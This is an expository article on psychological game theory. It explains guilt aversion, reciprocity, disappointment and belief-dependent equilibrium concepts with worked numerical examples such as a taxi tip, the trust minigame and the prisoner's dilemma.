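# Psychological game theory: guilt aversion, reciprocity, esteem and other payoffs that depend on beliefs

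## Games, payoffs and beliefs about beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on the choices of several people. Psychological game theory is a branch of it in which people may care about beliefs as well as results. A passenger who tips a taxi driver because she would hate to disappoint him cares about what he expected. Someone deciding whether to return a favour may care whether the other person meant it kindly. Economists use the theory to model guilt, anger, reciprocity and the wish to be well thought of, and they test many of these models in laboratory games played for real money.

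### Rules, money and what people want

A game form specifies who can do what, in which order, and who receives what as a result. What a player receives, usually money, is the player's material payoff. The dictator game has one of the simplest game forms. One player divides a sum, say 10 dollars, between herself and a second player, who has no choice to make. If she hands over 2 dollars, the material payoffs are 8 and 2.

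In the trust minigame, player 1 moves first and either takes a safe payoff, which leaves each player with 5, or trusts player 2. If trusted, player 2 either shares, which leaves each player with 10, or grabs, which leaves player 2 with 14 and player 1 with nothing. These amounts come from the manuscript of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's (2020) survey of the field, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*. Other economists use different amounts with the same structure.

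A game form alone is not enough to predict behaviour, because it doesn't specify what the players want. We represent this with utility, the number each player tries to make as large as possible. A player who is unsure of the outcome maximizes average utility, weighting each possibility by its probability. A selfish player's utility is their material payoff, so a selfish dictator keeps all 10 dollars.

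Game theorists never had to assume selfishness, though. An altruist's utility goes up when the other player gets more money. A player may also dislike inequality, and Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave this dislike, which they call inequity aversion, a formula that economists still use. For two players, where x is a player's own money and y the other's, utility is

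x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

Here max(y − x, 0) means "y − x if that is positive, otherwise zero", so α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, since being behind usually hurts more. A dictator with β = 0.6 who keeps everything gets 10 − 0.6·10 = 4, while an even split gives her 5, so she splits. With β = 0.4, keeping everything gives her 6, so she keeps it. The formula predicts that dictators will almost always give either half or nothing, but Fehr and Schmidt concede that dictator experiments suggest a more gradual dislike of being ahead in a fair number of people.

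Selfish, altruistic and inequity-averse players all attach a fixed utility to each outcome. A dictator of any of these types who ends up with 7 while the other player has 3 gets the same utility whether the other player was hoping for 1 or for 9.

### Equilibrium, and the ordinary role of beliefs

When several players choose, each has to think about what the others will do. Economists usually predict their choices by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where everyone correctly expects the others' choices and nobody could do better by switching alone. The textbook example is the "battle of the sexes". Two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers boxing. In the version in Rabin's (1993) *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, with the stakes set at 1, an evening together at the opera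 is worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Boxing together is worth 1 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, and an evening apart is worth 0 to each. Leaving random choices aside, the game has two equilibria, one where both players go to the opera and one where both go to the boxing.

Beliefs already matter here, because player 1 goes to the boxing if he expects player 2 to be there. What a player expects people to do is a first-order belief, and all of game theory depends on such beliefs. In an ordinary game, a player uses them to predict which outcome a choice will lead to, but they do not affect how good that outcome is for the player.

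### The taxi tip

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey opens with the example of a passenger who takes a cab from the airport in a foreign country and will never meet the driver again. She has M dollars in her wallet and chooses a tip t, which leaves her with M − t and the driver with t. Structurally, this is a dictator game. She knows exactly what each tip will lead to, so if her utility depended only on who ends up with what, the driver's hopes could not affect her choice.

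This passenger, however, feels guilty when she lets people down, and she gives exactly what she thinks the driver expects. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the tip he expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give her the utility

(M − t) − θ·max(τ − t, 0).

The first part is the money she keeps. The second is her guilt, which is proportional to how far the tip falls short of the driver's expectation. Her guilt sensitivity, θ (theta), is how much utility she loses for each dollar of shortfall. If the tip is above τ, the second part is zero.

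Suppose she has 10 dollars. The table lists her utility from tips of 0 to 7 dollars for two levels of guilt sensitivity and two levels of expectation.

| Tip | θ = 1.5, driver expects 3 | θ = 0.5, driver expects 3 | θ = 1.5, driver expects 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
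| 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With θ = 1.5 and a driver who expects 3, her best tip is 3, which gives her a utility of 7; leaving nothing would give her 5.5. Each dollar up to the third costs her 1 and reduces her guilt by 1.5, after which she has no guilt left to avoid. With θ = 0.5, each of those dollars reduces her guilt by only 0.5, so she leaves nothing, feels somewhat guilty, and still gets 8.5 instead of 7. The threshold is θ = 1, where she is indifferent among all tips from nothing up to τ.

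The last column has the same passenger, wallet, possible tips and monetary payoffs from each tip as the first. Only the driver's expectation has changed, rising from 3 to 6. The passenger now tips 6, and her utility falls from 7 to 4.

An inequity-averse passenger would not adjust the tip to the driver's expectation. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, counting only the wallet and the tip, the best tip is 5 dollars with β = 0.6 and nothing with β = 0.4, whether the driver expects 3 or 6. An altruist's best tip doesn't depend on the expectation either. A single generous tip is therefore poor evidence of guilt, because a passenger could tip 5 dollars out of a preference for equal shares or a belief that the driver expects 5. To distinguish these motives, one has to change the expectation, hold everything else fixed and see whether the tip changes.

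Economists call a motive belief-dependent when it responds to beliefs in this direct way. A game form joined to utilities that include such motives is a psychological game. (The general definition takes more care, mainly over whose beliefs may count and at what moment.)

### Could ordinary utilities do the job?

A sceptic might say that τ is just another fact about the world, like the size of the wallet, and that for any given τ the passenger's utility is an ordinary function of the tip. Ordinary game theory can handle unknown facts through games of incomplete information, in which utilities can depend on things that some players do not know, such as another player's talent or taste.

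Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, explain why the two cases differ. A player's talent comes from outside the game, so the analyst takes it as given. The driver's expectation is a belief about how this game will go, so the analyst has to explain it together with the tip. In equilibrium, the driver's expectation is correct. If θ = 1.5, an expectation of 3 dollars produces a tip of 3 dollars, and the same is true of any other amount up to the full 10 dollars. If θ = 0.5, only an expectation of zero can be correct. The rules and the passenger's preferences therefore don't determine the tip when she is more prone to guilt.

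Rabin has an even stronger argument, again from the battle of the sexes. Suppose player 1 goes to the opera and player 2 goes to the boxing, and each expected this. Player 1 then thinks that player 2 knew he was going to the opera and gave up a pleasant evening of her own to spoil his. If he is angry enough, he would rather stay at the opera than join her, even though joining her would give him a higher material payoff. She reasons the same way about him, so this hostile outcome is an equilibrium.

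In both this hostile case and the friendly one, player 2 is at the boxing and player 1 chooses between joining her and sitting alone at the opera. He strictly prefers to join her in the friendly case and strictly prefers not to in the hostile one. No fixed pair of payoffs for these outcomes can produce both rankings, so altruism, envy or any other taste for outcomes cannot explain them. The cases differ in what player 1 thinks player 2 expected of him.

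Economists don't need the more complicated theory for every purpose. Fehr and Schmidt knew Rabin's work and agreed that intentions matter. They left intentions out of their own model because psychological game theory was much harder to apply, and because Rabin's model covered only two players choosing at the same time, while they wanted to study markets and group contributions. That was reasonable for their questions, but their model is a poor choice for studying how people respond to expectations, because its formula rules out any direct response by assumption.

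### Beliefs about beliefs

The driver's expectation of the tip is a first-order belief. The passenger cannot see it, so she relies on what she thinks he expects, which is a second-order belief (a belief about another player's first-order belief). In Rabin's example, too, player 1 takes the missed evening as an insult because of a second-order belief. Players can also hold beliefs about second-order beliefs, and so on, but much of the applied work stops at the first two levels.

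In the worked example, the passenger was confident in her guess of τ. Suppose instead that θ = 1.5 and she thinks τ is equally likely to be 3 or 6. Each dollar she gives above 3 reduces her guilt only if τ is 6, so it costs her 1 and saves 0.75 on average, and she stops at 3. *Dynamic psychological games* uses a slightly different version, in which the guilt term contains her average guess instead of τ itself. She would then give 4.50. The two versions agree whenever she is sure what the driver expects, but a reader comparing papers on guilt should check which one each paper uses.

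A cruder problem with the formula is that it counts every expectation, reasonable or not. If the driver expects all 10 dollars and θ = 1.5, the passenger hands over the whole wallet, because her utility is then 0, compared with −5 if she leaves nothing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that this may be unrealistic. A real passenger might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. They include unreasonable expectations to keep the model simple.

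Motives other than guilt also depend on beliefs, and the beliefs are not always about money. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give examples at the start of *Dynamic psychological games*. A woman pushes a man over, and whether he throws a bucket of water at her depends on whether he thinks she was trying to hug him. An unemployed woman looks for work while a taxpaying neighbour watches, and she cares what he will conclude about her from her effort. A doctor must decide whether to prescribe the best treatment to an anxious patient when the prescription would reveal to her how ill she is.

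### A short history

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced the general framework in *Psychological games and sequential rationality* (1989), though Gilboa and Schmeidler had anticipated some of its themes in 1988. Geanakoplos (1996) later applied it to two puzzles in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, where an extra option can leave a person worse off because it changes what someone else expects of him. Rabin (1993) started from an ordinary game with material payoffs and derived the psychological game from assumptions about kindness, so that other economists could apply the model to their own games. Battigalli and Dufwenberg did something similar for guilt in *Guilt in Games* (2007), for a much wider class of game forms. Their 2009 paper rebuilt the framework. In the 1989 version, utility could depend only on a player's own beliefs from before the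 start of play, and the analysis covered only equilibrium. The new version let utility also depend on beliefs that change during play, other people's beliefs and players' plans, and it allowed predictions without assuming that everyone's expectations are correct. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, whose manuscript opens with the taxi ride, appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2022.

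## How a psychological game is defined and solved

### Utility, paths and plans

The taxi passenger makes a single choice, and the only belief that matters to her is the driver's expectation. In games with more players and more moves, several people hold beliefs about each other and revise them as they watch what happens. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition covers nearly all such cases.

A path of play is a complete sequence of moves, including chance moves such as the roll of a die. The trust minigame has three paths: player 1 takes the safe payoff, player 1 trusts and player 2 shares, or player 1 trusts and player 2 grabs. A player's first-order beliefs are the probabilities he assigns to the paths before the game starts and at every later point. They include his beliefs about his own moves, which make up his plan.

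In an ordinary game, player i's utility is u_i(z), where z is the path of play. In a psychological game it is

u_i(z, α),

where α (alpha) stands for the first-order beliefs of all the players. An ordinary game is the special case where α makes no difference.

The formula contains only first-order beliefs, but a player who cares about someone else's expectation still needs second-order beliefs to choose, as the passenger did when she was unsure what the driver expected. A player's plan is rational if every action she expects to take with positive probability has the highest expected utility at the point where she would take it.

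Utility could also depend directly on second-order or higher-order beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg leave this out because the main motive that requires it is a version of guilt that depends on how much others blame the player.

### Equilibrium when all beliefs are correct

In the original framework of Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), a player's utility depends on the outcome and on her beliefs before play. These can include her beliefs about what others will do, her beliefs about their beliefs, and so on at every level. Beliefs at different levels must be coherent. If player 1's second-order beliefs imply a 30% chance that player 2 goes to the opera, player 1's first-order beliefs must imply the same chance.

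A psychological Nash equilibrium consists of a strategy and a set of beliefs for each player, and it has to meet two conditions:

- All beliefs are correct. Everyone is certain which strategies the others are using, certain that the others are certain, and so on.
- Given these beliefs, no player can raise her expected utility by switching to another strategy.

If a strategy is random, correct beliefs match its probabilities. The second condition holds beliefs fixed while a player considers switching strategies, because considering an unexpected action doesn't change what others expect.

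The 1989 paper opens with a woman who can send a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. The paper describes this in words, but a simple formula can represent it. Let q be the probability he assigns to receiving flowers. Her utility is then 1 − q if she sends flowers and q if she sends chocolates.

Suppose she sends flowers for certain. In equilibrium he knows this, so q = 1, and she would switch because flowers give her 0 while chocolates would give her 1. If she sends chocolates for certain, she would switch to flowers for the same reason. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomness. She is willing to randomize only if both gifts are equally good, which requires 1 − q = q. In the only equilibrium, she sends each gift half the time and he expects this.

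An ordinary game with one active player can't reproduce her behaviour. If flowers were worth a fixed amount a and chocolates a fixed amount b, sending flowers with probability p and chocolates otherwise would give her an average payoff of p·a + (1 − p)·b. This is never more than the larger of a and b, so at least one of the pure choices is always an equilibrium.

A game can also have several equilibria when beliefs are correct, even if only one player has a real decision to make. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) work through another example from the 1989 paper. Player 1 submits a proposal, and chance sends it to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Player 3 always prefers to reject. Player 2 gets 1 from rejecting and 6·c from accepting, where c is the probability he thinks player 1 assigns to acceptance. He is therefore more willing to accept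 if player 1 seems confident.

If player 2 accepts with probability p whenever he gets the proposal, the overall chance of acceptance is p/2. In equilibrium everyone knows this, so c = p/2, and accepting gives him 3p. He prefers to reject if p = 0, prefers to accept if p = 1, and is indifferent if p = 1/3, so each of these values gives an equilibrium.

Player 1 wants the proposal to succeed, but she is worst off in the equilibrium where it has the best chance, because her feelings depend on her hopes. Her utility is 1 + 2c after an acceptance and −8c after a rejection, where c is now her own estimate. When p = 1, she gets 2 half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of −1. When p = 0, she expects rejection and gets 0.

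### Turning it back into an ordinary game

Some economists still prefer standard tools, which can handle certain motives. In a Bayesian game, the usual model of incomplete information, each player has a "type" that carries private information and beliefs about the other players' types. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) uses one to model embarrassment. A teacher asks a yes-or-no question to a student who has no idea of the answer. A correct answer is worth 5 and passing is worth −2. A wrong answer is worth −5 if a classmate doesn't know the answer either, but −15 if the classmate does. Guessing is worth 0 on average in the first case, so the student guesses, and −5 in the second, so the student passes.

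This works because the classmate's belief is about a fact, the right answer. Types in a standard Bayesian game don't include beliefs about which strategy someone will choose, so the model can't represent a wish to surprise. Bjorndahl and colleagues solve this by giving each player an intended strategy, which others can have beliefs about, and a separate actual strategy. The two must match in equilibrium. The equilibria of the 1989 framework are then a special case.

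Another method is to turn beliefs into actions. If player 1 cares what an onlooker thinks of her, the economist can add a step in which the onlooker reports an estimate of her character and gets a higher payoff for a more accurate one. Player 1's utility then depends on the report instead of the onlooker's belief. Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that the two games are equivalent as long as player 1 believes the onlooker is rational. They still object to the claim that this makes psychological games unnecessary, because the real onlooker does nothing and nobody has shown that every interesting psychological game has an ordinary equivalent.

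Battigalli and Dufwenberg also give an example of an indirect method leading to a mistake. The 1989 paper defined equilibrium by fixing everyone's beliefs, solving the ordinary game that results, and keeping the solutions that make the beliefs true. It then applied this method to a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which players "tremble", choosing every action with at least a tiny probability. It included a game with no such equilibrium. But if players tremble, correct beliefs have to allow for the trembles, and this changes utilities too. Once they took this into account, the game was no longer a counterexample.

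Treating beliefs as actions makes more sense when people actually announce their beliefs. In *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025), each player chooses how to behave and what to say publicly about the right thing to do. Players like to agree with what others say and to act consistently with their own statements. Because the statements are choices, an ordinary payoff table can include them. The payoffs don't depend on what players privately expect of each other.

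### Beliefs that change during play

The 1989 framework left out beliefs that change during play, partly because nobody had yet worked out a formal theory of how hierarchies of beliefs change as a game goes on. Battigalli and Siniscalchi published one in 1999, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg used it to build their 2009 framework, which let economists model someone who responds to a kindness she didn't expect.

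Games with several moves are harder to solve when beliefs matter. Economists often solve ordinary games by backward induction, working out the best last move, then the best move before it, and so on to the start. This can fail in a psychological game because the best last move may depend on what someone expected earlier. In *Whataboutism* (2026), for example, members of two camps decide in turn whether to support a speech act or end the exchange. The payoff from supporting it depends partly on how likely it was, before play began, that behaviour in a different situation would provide material for a "what about" rebuttal. Looking ahead from the current move isn't enough to work this out, so the model uses a version of the 1989 equilibrium in which everyone chooses optimally at every point, given the strategies for the whole game.

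Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, revised the framework again and paid more attention to intentions. In the 2009 version, players always do what they planned, and everyone knows this. If player 1 trusts player 2 in the trust minigame, she has to conclude that he meant to. The 2019 version treats following one's plan as part of being rational, so she may instead suspect that he trusted her by mistake. This matters if she cares about how much money he was expecting, because he expected 10 times the probability he gave to her sharing if he planned to trust her, but 5 if he planned to take the safe payoff.

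Beliefs at the end of the game depend on terminal information, which is what each player, including any onlooker, knows at that point. Formally, it is a division of the paths of play into groups that the player cannot tell apart. Ordinary game theory omits it because nobody has a decision left to make. It matters in psychological games when someone cares about final beliefs, as in an experiment where people privately roll a die and report the result for money.

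Regret also depends on what people know or believe at the end. A gambler who sees where the roulette wheel stops knows what every other bet would have paid. Each outcome then comes with a fixed amount of regret, which an ordinary game can model. In the trust minigame, a player 1 who takes the safe 5 never finds out what player 2 would have done, so how much he regrets his choice depends on what he believes she would have done. He regrets it if he thinks she would have shared, which would have given him 10, but not if he thinks she would have grabbed.

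### Disappointment and the player's own plan

A player's expectations depend partly on what he plans to do, so a motive that involves his own expectations can make a plan good simply because he has adopted it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg demonstrate this with disappointment. A single player either stays, which gives him a sure amount, or bets on a coin flip that pays 0 or 2. His utility is

money received − θ·max(money expected − money received, 0).

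Here θ measures how much he dislikes disappointment. The expectation is the one he had before choosing, given his plan. Suppose θ = 2 and the sure amount is 0.6.

If he plans to stay, he expects 0.6, and staying gives him 0.6. Betting would give him 2 if he wins and 0 − 2·0.6 = −1.2 if he loses, for an average of 0.4. If he plans to bet, he expects 1. Betting then gives him 2 if he wins and −2 if he loses, for an average of 0. Staying would leave him 0.4 short of his expectation and give him 0.6 − 2·0.4 = −0.2.

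| Plan | Money expected | Utility from staying | Utility from betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bet | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

He would lose by departing from whichever plan he has. In an ordinary decision problem, two different plans can both be optimal only if they are equally good. Here, with θ = 2, each plan is strictly optimal when he holds it, for any sure amount between 1/2 and 2/3.

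Planning to stay is better for the player, since it gives him 0.6 instead of 0, but knowing this doesn't help him once he expects a bet. Kőszegi and Rabin, who developed a closely related theory of gains and losses, call any plan that a person would carry out a "personal equilibrium" and the best such plan the "preferred personal equilibrium".

The result depends on when expectations adjust. In the older theories of Bell and of Loomes and Sugden, the player compares what he gets with what he expected once he had made his choice. Staying then always gives 0.6 and betting always gives 0, so he stays. This way of modeling expectations seems better when a long time passes between the choice and the coin flip, because the player has time to get used to his decision.

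Both plans can also fail. Suppose the sure amount is 0.5, θ = 4, and the player ignores the first 0.5 of any disappointment. If he plans to stay, losing the bet wouldn't bother him, so betting is worth 1 and he prefers it. If he plans to bet, the disappointment of losing would reduce the value of betting to 0, so he prefers the sure 0.5. The only rational plan is to bet with probability one half. He then expects 0.75, and both options are worth 0.5.

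### Equilibrium or step-by-step reasoning

Equilibrium requires players to be right about each other's beliefs, which is a strong assumption. A player who meets a stranger for a single game has no obvious way to learn what the stranger expects, let alone what the stranger thinks the player expects.

Rationalizability is a weaker requirement. We first rule out every choice that isn't a best reply to any beliefs. We then rule out choices that make sense only for someone who thinks that others might make the choices already ruled out, and repeat this until no more can be ruled out. The remaining choices are the ones that rational players could make if they believe that everyone is rational, believe that everyone believes this, and so on. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) proves this equivalence for ordinary games with infinitely many choices, provided that payoffs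 are continuous and the sets of choices are compact (a closed interval, for example). In a psychological game, we have to rule out beliefs along with choices, because a player's best choice can depend on what others believe.

The proposal game shows how this works if rejecting gives player 2 a utility of 4 instead of 1. Accepting could be worth as much as 6 to player 2 if player 1 might be certain of success. But player 3 always rejects, and player 1 can work this out, so she can't put the chance of acceptance above 1/2. Player 2 can work that out too, so accepting is worth at most 3 to him, and he rejects. Player 1 can then predict that the proposal will fail. This outcome is also the only equilibrium, but we reached it without assuming that anyone's beliefs are correct.

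In the original version, where rejecting gives player 2 only 1, both of his choices are rationalizable. He may accept because he thinks player 1 is confident when she actually expects a rejection. Equilibrium rules out such mistaken beliefs. In the flowers example, either gift is rationalizable, whereas equilibrium requires a coin toss. Rationalizability therefore often makes weaker predictions than equilibrium.

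Battigalli and Dufwenberg think that economists assume equilibrium far too readily. They recommend rationalizability for games people play once, and self-confirming equilibrium, where beliefs may be wrong as long as they fit what the players have observed, for games people play repeatedly. They consider the usual equilibrium assumption justified only in rare cases, mainly when it gives the same prediction as one of these alternatives. Their argument is convincing for one-off games between strangers, which include many laboratory experiments. Experimenters can often avoid the issue by asking players what they believe and checking whether their choices are best replies to those beliefs.

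### Utility over descriptions

The flowers example treats expectation as a matter of degree, but people may think more crudely, as in "she's expecting it" or "she isn't". *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) allows for this by defining utility on descriptions of the world. The modeller picks a formal language, and a situation is a complete and consistent set of statements in it. Players can prefer one situation to another only if the language can express the difference. A language that describes only the players' moves gives an ordinary game. Adding statements of the form "player 1 believes that..." gives a psychological game, and a language with few such statements gives coarse beliefs.

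Coarse beliefs can remove the coin-toss solution. Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if she isn't certain that he will. If there is any chance that he won't propose, she can't be certain, so he strictly prefers to propose and has no reason to randomize. If he is sure to propose, she is certain of it in equilibrium, and he prefers to wait. The game therefore has no equilibrium. In the flowers example, utility changed gradually with the man's expectation, but Bob's utility jumps when Alice becomes certain.

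Bjorndahl and colleagues find the same problem in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. But neither player wants to confirm low expectations, so defecting gives a player −1 if the other was certain that he would. If Alice cooperates with any positive probability, Bob can't be certain that she will defect, so the ordinary payoffs apply and she should always defect. If she always defects, Bob is certain of it in equilibrium, and she should cooperate. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if the players can randomize. Yet both choices are rationalizable, because a player should cooperate if he thinks the other is certain he will defect, and defect if he thinks the other expects him to cooperate.

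Some unusual games don't even have a rationalizable strategy. In one variant of the proposal story, Bob wants to propose only if Alice doesn't suspect it, doesn't suspect that he suspects that she suspects it, and so on without end. Neither proposing nor waiting is rationalizable. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that a rationalizable strategy always exists if each player's utility depends on a finite number of statements, which is true of most games worth studying. They suggest that the lack of equilibria in some games may be a reason to question the concept of equilibrium, not to avoid coarse beliefs.

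### Finding equilibria by computer

Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended PRISM-games, a program that checks models of interacting agents, to find psychological equilibria. They know of no earlier software that does this. For each player, the software lists every set of actions that the player might use with positive probability. For each combination of these sets, it searches for probabilities that satisfy the equilibrium conditions and give the highest total utility. A player with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, and these numbers multiply across players, so the method is efficient only for small games.

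In one of their examples, a pedestrian decides whether to cross illegally in front of a car, while the driver decides whether to slow down. The pedestrian's fear of a penalty rises with the probability of crossing, multiplied by a constant μ. The software always finds an equilibrium where the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. With μ = 2, it also finds one where the car slows down three quarters of the time and the pedestrian crosses half the time, which could end in a collision. With μ = 5, only the safe equilibrium remains.

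The software can also handle repeated encounters. A version with ten rounds had 506 states and took about a minute to solve. To use backward induction, however, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to assume that utility at each point depends only on beliefs about the moves made at that point. They have not yet included beliefs that change during play.

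## Guilt aversion and the cost of letting someone down

### The simple-guilt formula

The taxi passenger's utility is a special case of a formula that Battigalli and Dufwenberg proposed in *Guilt in Games*. They call the motive simple guilt. A player i who feels it toward player j has the utility

π_i − θ·max(E_j − π_j, 0),

where π_i and π_j are the two players' material payoffs, E_j is the payoff that j expected before play started, and θ is i's guilt sensitivity. If i could disappoint several people, the formula has a guilt term for each of them, and θ may be higher for one than for another.

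In the 2007 paper's slightly more complicated version, a player feels guilty only about the part of the shortfall she could have prevented. Battigalli and Dufwenberg drop this refinement in their survey because the part she couldn't prevent is the same whatever she does and so doesn't affect her choice.

The formula describes what a player tries to maximize. What she ends up feeling may differ, since she may never learn what j expected or received.

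### Thresholds in the trust minigame

In the trust minigame, sharing gives each player 10, which is the most player 1 could have expected, so player 2 has no guilt and her utility is 10. If she grabs, she gets 14 and he gets nothing. He falls short by everything he expected, so her utility is 14 − θ·E, where E is his expected payoff. She therefore shares if

θ·E > 4.

| θ | Player 2 shares if E is above | Her choice after player 1 trusts her |
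|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.33 | Grabs, since E is at most 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | Depends on what she thinks he expects |
| 0.7 | 5.71 | Depends on what she thinks he expects |
| 1.0 | 4 | Shares |

If θ is below 0.4, player 2 grabs even if player 1 was certain she would share. If θ is between 0.4 and 0.8, her choice depends on her second-order belief. With θ = 0.5, for instance, she shares only if she thinks he expected more than 8, which means he put the chance of sharing above 80%.

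Suppose θ is above 0.8 and player 1 cares only about money. He wouldn't give up a safe 5 unless he expected at least 5 from trusting player 2. She can infer this, and θ·E is then above 4, so she shares. If player 1 knows that she will reason this way, he trusts her. Dufwenberg called this argument psychological forward induction in 2002. (In ordinary game theory, forward induction means inferring from a player's past move what that player must have been planning or expecting.) The argument works even if player 1 planned to take the safe payoff and trusted her by mistake, because he was then expecting 5.

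### How much cooperation guilt can support

In the middle range, guilt makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose again that θ = 0.5. If both players expect sharing, E is 10 and grabbing is worth 14 − 5 = 9 to player 2, so she shares and player 1 is right to trust her. If both expect grabbing, player 1 plans to take the safe payoff and E is 5. Grabbing is then worth 14 − 2.5 = 11.5 to player 2, so she would grab if trusted, and player 1 is right not to trust her. Both outcomes are equilibria, and a promise to share might move the players from the bad one to the good one by changing what they expect.

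The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 against 0 for a lone defector), players who expect each other to cooperate each expect 3, so a lone defector's utility is 5 − 3θ. Cooperation is an equilibrium if θ is at least 2/3. But if each expects the other to defect, neither expects more than 1. Defecting then disappoints nobody and pays more than cooperating, so mutual defection is an equilibrium no matter how guilt-prone the players are.

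Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove a general result for each half of this example, both for games without chance moves. The first concerns an outcome that, compared with any other, is better for at least one player. If everyone's guilt sensitivity is high enough, some equilibrium leads to that outcome. The second result is that when everyone chooses at the same time, every pure-strategy equilibrium between players who care only about money is still an equilibrium when they feel guilt. When players move in sequence, guilt can eliminate such an equilibrium. In the trust minigame, the outcome without trust is no longer an equilibrium when θ is above 0.8.

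### When players don't know each other's guilt sensitivity

These calculations assume that player 1 knows player 2's θ, which is unrealistic for strangers in a laboratory. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni drop this assumption in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* (2014). In one of their examples, converted here to the payoffs above, player 2's θ is either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Player 1 estimates the chance that it is above 0.8 as h, and player 2 doesn't know h.

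If player 2 shares when her θ is high and grabs when it is low, player 1 expects 10·h from trusting her, so he trusts her if h is above one half. If player 2 initially considers every h from 0 to 1 equally likely, her first estimate of his expected payoff from trusting is 5. Once he trusts her, she rules out the lower half of the range and raises her estimate to 7.5. This is enough to make the guilt-prone player 2 share, as player 1 assumed.

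Player 2's decision depends on what she thinks, after learning player 1's move, that he expects. An experimenter who asks her before she learns the move may therefore measure the wrong belief.

Forward induction is weaker if player 1 is also prone to guilt. Suppose he thinks player 2 expects a payoff of 10. Taking the safe payoff would leave her with 5, so if his own θ is 0.4, the safe option is worth only 5 − 0.4·5 = 3 to him. Trusting her is worth 10 times the probability that she shares, so he trusts her whenever he puts that probability above 30%. Player 2 can then infer only that he expected at least 3 from trusting her. For this inference alone to make her share, her θ has to be above 1.33 instead of 0.8.

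Attanasi and colleagues analyse both cases. They think it may be reasonable to assume a selfish player 1 if he represents a firm and player 2 is a worker, while guilt on both sides may suit experiments that draw both players from the same population. Even in such experiments, they consider it plausible that people feel guilt only in the role of player 2. Their evidence includes research on the hormone oxytocin, in which second movers with higher levels shared more, but first movers with higher levels did not show more trust. This is only indirect evidence about guilt, so who feels it remains an open question.

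### Tipping when the expectation is uncertain

The passenger in the taxi has a different problem, because she can choose any tip and has to decide how much disappointment to risk. One more dollar costs her 1. It reduces her guilt by θ if the driver expects more than she is already giving, and otherwise it does nothing. She should therefore keep raising the tip as long as

θ × (probability that the driver expects more than the current tip) > 1.

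Suppose θ = 4 and she thinks the driver's expectation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8 dollars. If she tips t, the probability that he expects more is (8 − t)/8. Four times this probability equals 1 when t = 6, so she tips 6 dollars. The table shows her utility if she has 10 dollars.

| Tip | Chance that he expects more | Average shortfall | Average guilt (θ = 4) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
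| 0 | 100% | 4.00 | 16.00 | −6.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.25 | 9.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 0.56 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

She tips 2 dollars more than the driver expects on average, and still accepts a one-in-four chance of disappointing him. In general, she raises the tip until the chance that he expects more falls to 1/θ. With θ = 2 she tips 4 dollars, and with θ = 1.5 she tips about 2.67 dollars.

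If she knew that he expected exactly 4 dollars, she would tip 4 in all three cases. Uncertainty therefore makes a very guilt-prone passenger more generous and a mildly guilt-prone one less generous. A researcher who knows only her average guess of what the driver expects can't predict the tip, unless the guilt term uses that average, as in the alternative version from *Dynamic psychological games*. That version gives a tip of 4 for any θ above 1.

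This complication does not arise in the trust minigame. If player 2 grabs, player 1's shortfall always equals the amount he expected, so only player 2's average guess of E matters.

Material payoffs can also depend on chance, and guilt may then make people too cautious with other people's money. In an example from *Guilt in Games*, Ann chooses between a safe option that gives Bob 5 dollars and a risky one that gives him 0 or 12 with equal probability. Her own payoff is the same either way. If Bob expects her to take the risk, he expects 6 dollars on average. The risky option then leaves him 6 short half the time, or 3 on average, while the safe one leaves him only 1 short. Ann chooses the safe option if she feels any guilt, although Bob would get 1 dollar more on average from the risky one. If he expects the safe option, she has even less reason to gamble.

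### Guilt from blame

A player with simple guilt dislikes disappointing someone even if he will never find out that she was responsible. Other people may care mainly about being found out, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg define a second motive, guilt from blame, to describe them.

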